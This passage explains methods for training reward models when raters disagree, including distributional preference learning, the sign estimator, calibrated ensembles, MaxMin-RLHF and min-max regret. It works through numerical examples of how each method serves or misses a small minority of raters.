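In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number. In the simpler of two versions, response $y$ has normally distributed scores with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is the chance that a score drawn for $y$ beats one drawn for $y'$:

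$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative log of this probability over the observed choices. The other version puts probabilities on a fixed grid of scores, so it can represent a response that most raters like and a few hate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise disagreement in a data set with $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. They tested it on HH, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With scores modelled as normal distributions, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels showing which half each comparison came from.

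A developer can use the spread by ranking each response by a low quantile of its scores, which penalises responses that some raters dislike. The next table shows how often each model ranked a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. All the models were trained on both halves of HH.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
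|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal scores | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal scores, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Grid of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Grid of scores, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the low quantile, both new models did worse than the standard one, so the improvement comes entirely from avoiding divisive responses.

Each hidden group in this test made up half of the data, and the method is much less sensitive to a rare type. It also counts a rater's own inconsistency as spread. In the running example, a population of identical raters who each pick A 80% of the time would already produce a wide spread. Adding the 1% minority would widen it by less than 3% if the gap between the mean scores stayed the same. Ranking by the lowest 1% of scores would help little, even for a 1% minority, because with normal scores that quantile is always 2.33 standard deviations below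 the mean, so it barely moves either.

### Estimating only the average reward

A developer might settle for knowing which response has the higher average reward. *The Sign Estimator* changes one part of the usual training for this purpose. Instead of matching how often raters choose each response, the developer looks for rewards that put the chosen response ahead as often as possible, by maximising

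$$\sum_i z_i\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(y_i)-r(y_i')\big),$$

where $z_i$ is +1 if the rater chose $y_i$ and −1 if the rater chose $y_i'$. Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard in general, so the experiments replace the sign function with a smooth curve that gets steeper during training.

The method assumes that tastes are symmetric around the average, as they are in a normal distribution. If so, the majority's choice on each pair is the response with the higher average reward. The standard fit can still get the ranking wrong under this assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses correctly if, instead, each rater's departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution. A rater type that objects to one kind of response violates that condition.

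A 1% minority also violates symmetry, because no equally unusual 1% balances it on the other side. This does no harm in the running example, where A has both the higher average reward and 79.4% of the choices. But suppose that 99% of raters prefer A by a reward gap of 0.1 and 1% prefer B by a gap of 20. B then has the higher average reward, by 0.10, but raters choose A 52% of the time, so the sign estimator ranks A first. However strongly the minority prefers B, it can bring A's share of choices below 50% only if the majority's gap is under about 0.02.

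The paper's motivating example has the same problem. In it, 70% of raters prefer one response by a gap of 1, and the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative. The standard method wrongly ranks the majority's favourite first. But raters choose that response at least 51% of the time, so the sign estimator would rank it first too.

The experiments are more encouraging about ordinary variation in preferences. GPT-4o-mini simulated 200 people, based on survey interviews, and supplied their preferences for 43,834 pairs of responses. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated reward weights and the true average from 63° with standard training to 41°, and disagreement with the average's choices from about 12% to 8%. It also beat MaxMin-RLHF's clustering method with two, three or five types, even though only the clustering used rater identities. *The Sign Estimator*, in its 2026 ICML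 version, also reports more accurate preference predictions on real human-feedback data. These results don't test a small, intense minority. Two random simulated people differed by only 10 percentage points on average in their chance of picking a response.

One drawback is slower learning. The proven error bound for linear rewards shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

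Shirali and colleagues keep the standard loss but correct it for variation between raters. If $\Delta$ is the average reward gap and $V$ is its variance across raters, a Taylor expansion gives

$$P(y \succ y') \approx \sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\Delta)\,V.$$

Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. The developer can estimate $V$ from two answers per rater, using the approximation described earlier.

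In a simulation with three equally common types, DPO favoured the middle type's preferred response, although the other two types' preferred responses had higher average rewards. The corrected version favoured those two responses.

The correction can't fix the estimate for a response that a small group hates, though. For a positive gap $\Delta$, the extra term lowers the predicted probability, so the fit makes the gap larger to compensate. In Shirali and colleagues' earlier example, 90% of raters mildly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The true average gap is −0.60, but the correction moves the estimate further from it, from 0.24 to 0.28. The correction helps when it changes the compromise among many responses, as in the simulation.

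In their language-model experiment, they tested a method that needs far more information, because every type must answer every comparison. The method trains only on comparisons where all types agree, and it raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They prove that with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that finds the right answer must discard comparisons on which types disagree. A developer who could get a minority answer to every comparison would have little need for this method, since those answers could train a minority reward model directly.

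### Matching vote shares with an ensemble

Another approach is to train several reward functions that disagree with one another in the same proportions as the raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an ensemble $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

For each pair of responses, $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the first one, $\hat p$ is the share of the ensemble's weight on members that score it higher, and the expectation is over pairs. The developer needs only several votes on each pair, not rater numbers.

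About $k = 1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward functions are provably enough. The proof draws $k$ raters at random and gives each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. If a share $p$ of all raters prefer the first option in a pair, the expected squared error on that pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k) = \varepsilon$. At least one sample of $k$ raters must do as well as the average.

This construction usually leaves out a type whose share is below $\varepsilon$. A type with share $\pi$ supplies $\pi k = \pi/(4\varepsilon)$ reward functions on average, which is less than 0.25 when $\pi < \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the ensemble has 25 members, and there is a 78% chance that none comes from a 1% minority.

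The calibration criterion allows even larger omissions. Removing a type from a perfect ensemble changes $\hat p$ by at most $\pi$ on any pair, so it adds at most $\pi^2$ to the squared error. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an ensemble could pass while missing a type with a 10% share. To rule out the loss of a 1% minority that always disagrees with the majority, the developer would need $\varepsilon$ below 0.0001. At that level, this construction uses more than 2,500 reward functions.

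Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight reward models on each of four data sets, fitting each new model to the errors left by the others. Ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward function that always picks a winner could. The gains levelled off at around six models. Each pair had between 3.5 and 10 votes on average, so these tests provide little evidence about a type so rare that it would seldom cast even one of those votes.

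A member that ranks B higher isn't necessarily a minority rater's reward function, either. Each reward function always ranks a given pair the same way, so in the running example functions that rank B higher must get 20.6% of the weight. Nearly all of that weight represents majority raters who sometimes pick B.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to remove extreme reward functions, in case one gives high reward to behaviour that most people would reject. The procedure discards the functions that differ most from the rest of the ensemble, up to a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 1% or more, the procedure could discard the functions of an opposed 1% minority first.

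### Training one language model for several types

Suppose that the developer has at least a rough reward model for each type. MaxMin-RLHF trains one language model to maximise the average reward of whichever type is worst off:

$$\max_{\text{model}}\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big],$$

with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. At each step, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest average reward and updates the language model towards that type's preferences.

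Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of simulated groups with conflicting preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred each trained model's responses to the original model's.

| Group | MaxMin | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
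| Pair 2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The comparison in the last column is unfair because MaxMin, which looks very good for minorities there, trained on equal groups. It gained between 0.8 and 8 points over a single reward model that also had equal groups. All six differences favour MaxMin, but with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. A smaller experiment used an 80:20 split. The trained model wrote film reviews that were positive, as the majority wanted, and short, as the minority wanted, but those two goals are easy to satisfy together.

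Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret instead. A type's regret is the reward it would get from a language model trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared model:

$$R_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{own model}}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shared model}}[r_k].$$

One method starts from the EM-DPO models and repeatedly retrains the shared model, giving more weight to raters from the types with the most regret.

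| Method | Largest regret, GlobalOpinionQA | Largest regret, MPI |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Random choice among the EM-DPO models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

On MPI, the shared model's regret was 17% lower than ordinary DPO's. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the result as almost halving regret, which is true relative to random choice. The calculation uses groups and rewards that EM-DPO estimated, so it can't show whether the shared model serves a group that EM-DPO missed or modeled incorrectly. The smallest real group in either data set had a 15% share.

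### When the minority's reward is wrong

Protecting the worst-off type can backfire if the developer has a poor estimate of what that type wants. In the next example, each number is a type's reward for a response.

| Response | Majority | Minority | Minority, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.39 |

The developer has plenty of minority comparisons between A and B, but only five between A and C. Four of the five raters chose C, so C's estimated reward is $\ln(4/1) = 1.39$ above A's. A minority rater actually has a 38% chance of choosing C over A, and at least four out of five will do so about 7% of the time. If there were 20 responses as bad as C, each with five comparisons, the chance that at least one looked this good would be 77%. Training a language model searches a far larger set of responses for high rewards, so it is likely to find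 some whose rewards are overestimated in this way.

With the true rewards and no penalty for drifting, MaxMin would choose B, which gives the worst-off type a reward of 1. With the estimated rewards, C appears to give both types at least 1.39, so the language model learns to produce C every time, even though both types rank it last.

In this case, the developer has correctly identified the minority as the worst-off type. A developer could also pick the wrong type, and the proof for SharedRep-RLHF by Mukherjee and colleagues treats the chance of that as a separate source of error.

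Minimising the largest regret does better on these numbers. It produces A about 31% of the time and B about 69%, and it never produces C because the majority would lose too much. But if the majority valued C at 1.9 instead of 1.5, the method would produce C more than half the time and never produce B.

Maximising the population's average reward would choose A under either set of minority rewards. Because the minority has a 1% share, the error in C's estimate changes C's average by only 0.019. That small share also means that the average gives the minority little protection.

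A more direct remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward before training. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* proves that this can work for a single reward model in cases where training on the unadjusted estimate fails. In the example, the standard error for C is $1/\sqrt{5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 1.12$, so subtracting 1.96 standard errors lowers its estimated reward from 1.39 to −0.81. If B's estimate comes from 100 comparisons, its reward falls only to 0.56, and MaxMin chooses B.

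If B also had only five comparisons, its reward would fall to about −1, and MaxMin would choose A, the majority's favourite. Pessimism prevents the developer from acting on an estimate that is high by chance, but it adds no information about the minority. Pessimism also differs from ranking by a low quantile in distributional preference learning, which would penalise disagreement between raters even with unlimited data.

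### The dispute over how to combine rewards

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), methods such as MaxMin make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but some of this work is not yet settled practice. Shirali and colleagues have a more basic objection, that preference data don't determine who is worst off.

Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant. Adding 5 to all of the minority's true rewards in the example would change none of its choices, but it would make the majority the worst-off type, and MaxMin would switch from B to A. Shirali and colleagues argue that a sensible rule should rank responses the same way whatever those constants are. They consider rules that score a response using only the types' rewards for that response. If shifting each type's rewards never changes the ranking, they argue, the difference between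 two combined scores can depend only on the differences in the types' rewards. Under mild conditions, that leaves only weighted sums plus a constant. Strictly, any rule that ranks responses in the same order as a weighted sum also qualifies, such as the cube of the average. They recommend giving every person equal weight, since unequal weights need a strong justification.

Chakraborty and colleagues start from the egalitarian principle that society should do as much as possible for its worst-off members. One language model has to serve everybody, and maximizing the average reward can serve a small group badly. In a two-way choice, a 1% minority would need a reward gap more than 99 times the majority's to change which response has the higher average. This is a serious reason not to rely on the average, but it doesn't answer the objection about constants. The published MaxMin algorithm compares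 the types' average rewards without first making them comparable.

Defenders of MaxMin could measure each type's reward from a natural starting point, such as the reward it gets from the original model. Regret uses the type's own best model as the starting point, so the constants cancel. Shirali and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because regret also depends on a type's rewards for other responses. They note that Borda count falls outside the proof for a similar reason.

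The average also treats a reward gap of 1 as equally important to every type, but the data don't show how much a gap matters to a rater. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap measures how consistently a rater chooses, so people who answer carelessly will have small gaps even on questions that matter enormously to them. Regret has the same weakness. As explained earlier, anonymous data may not reveal the average either. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that any algorithm's estimate of it can be arbitrarily far off, even with just two raters, two responses and unlimited data.

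Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A weighted sum allows this. For example, the developer could give a 1% type half the total weight. However, fixed weights wouldn't adjust if another type became worse off.

The objection about constants seems to rule out using MaxMin on raw rewards, but not minimising the largest regret. Choosing between minimising the largest regret and using the average depends on values and, for a rare type, also on risk, because any rule that gives the minority real influence gives the same influence to errors in its estimated rewards.

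### Bounds, detection limits and direct questions

A developer who can't estimate the minority's preferences can still work out whether a decision depends on them. Suppose that the pooled chance of picking A over B is 0.794 and the minority's share is known to be 1%. If all majority raters are alike, their chance of picking A is between 0.792 and 0.802, while the minority's could be anything from zero to one. If no rater's reward gap exceeds 5 in either direction, the average gap is between 1.33 and 1.37 in A's favor, so A has the higher average reward whichever option the minority prefers. Without that limit, B could have the higher average only if minority raters preferred it by a gap of about 138 or more.

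The limit on the size of the gap has to come from outside the data, because choices barely distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100. Procaccia and colleagues' result shows why the developer needs this limit. These bounds don't help determine what would serve the minority, but reporting "between zero and one" is still better than a point estimate of 0.5 that depends on a guess about the majority.

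When a search finds no minority, the developer should report the smallest minority share the search could have detected. For example, with 10,000 raters, ten comparisons each and choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, BIC would detect a minority with opposite preferences about half the time if it made up 0.2% of raters, and about nine times in ten if it made up 0.3%. The smallest detectable share is larger when the types' preferences are more similar.

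These figures assume that the algorithm finds the best fit. To check this, the developer can reverse all the answers of a random 1% of raters, rerun the whole analysis and see whether it identifies those raters. The experiment that planted opposed groups in PRISM's comparisons shows that this test is feasible on real data, although its groups weren't this rare.

Asking minority raters directly takes far fewer people than fitting a reward model. If 20 of them compare A and B, about 16 will choose B. If they had no preference, 16 or more would choose B only 0.6% of the time. At the screening costs calculated earlier, finding and paying 20 of them would cost roughly £1,000. They could also explain what the developer's features leave out. Asking them only works if the developer already suspects that the group exists and can recognise its members, and 20 people may not represent everyone in it.

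Users can also state their preferences when they use the language model, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how common those preferences are. Halpern and colleagues suggest keeping several trained models and choosing the one whose description best matches what the user asks for. The system could also show answers from several models side by side. They didn't test either option with users. They also cite evidence that simply telling a language model to adopt a viewpoint often produces inconsistent or stereotyped answers, so a stated preference may not be enough if none of the models has learned to satisfy it.

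A few comparisons from the user can supplement a stated preference. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, ten were enough to improve on a single reward model, but five were not.

Relying on stated preferences requires users to know what they are missing. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the college-admissions chatbot, a low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't think to ask for it.
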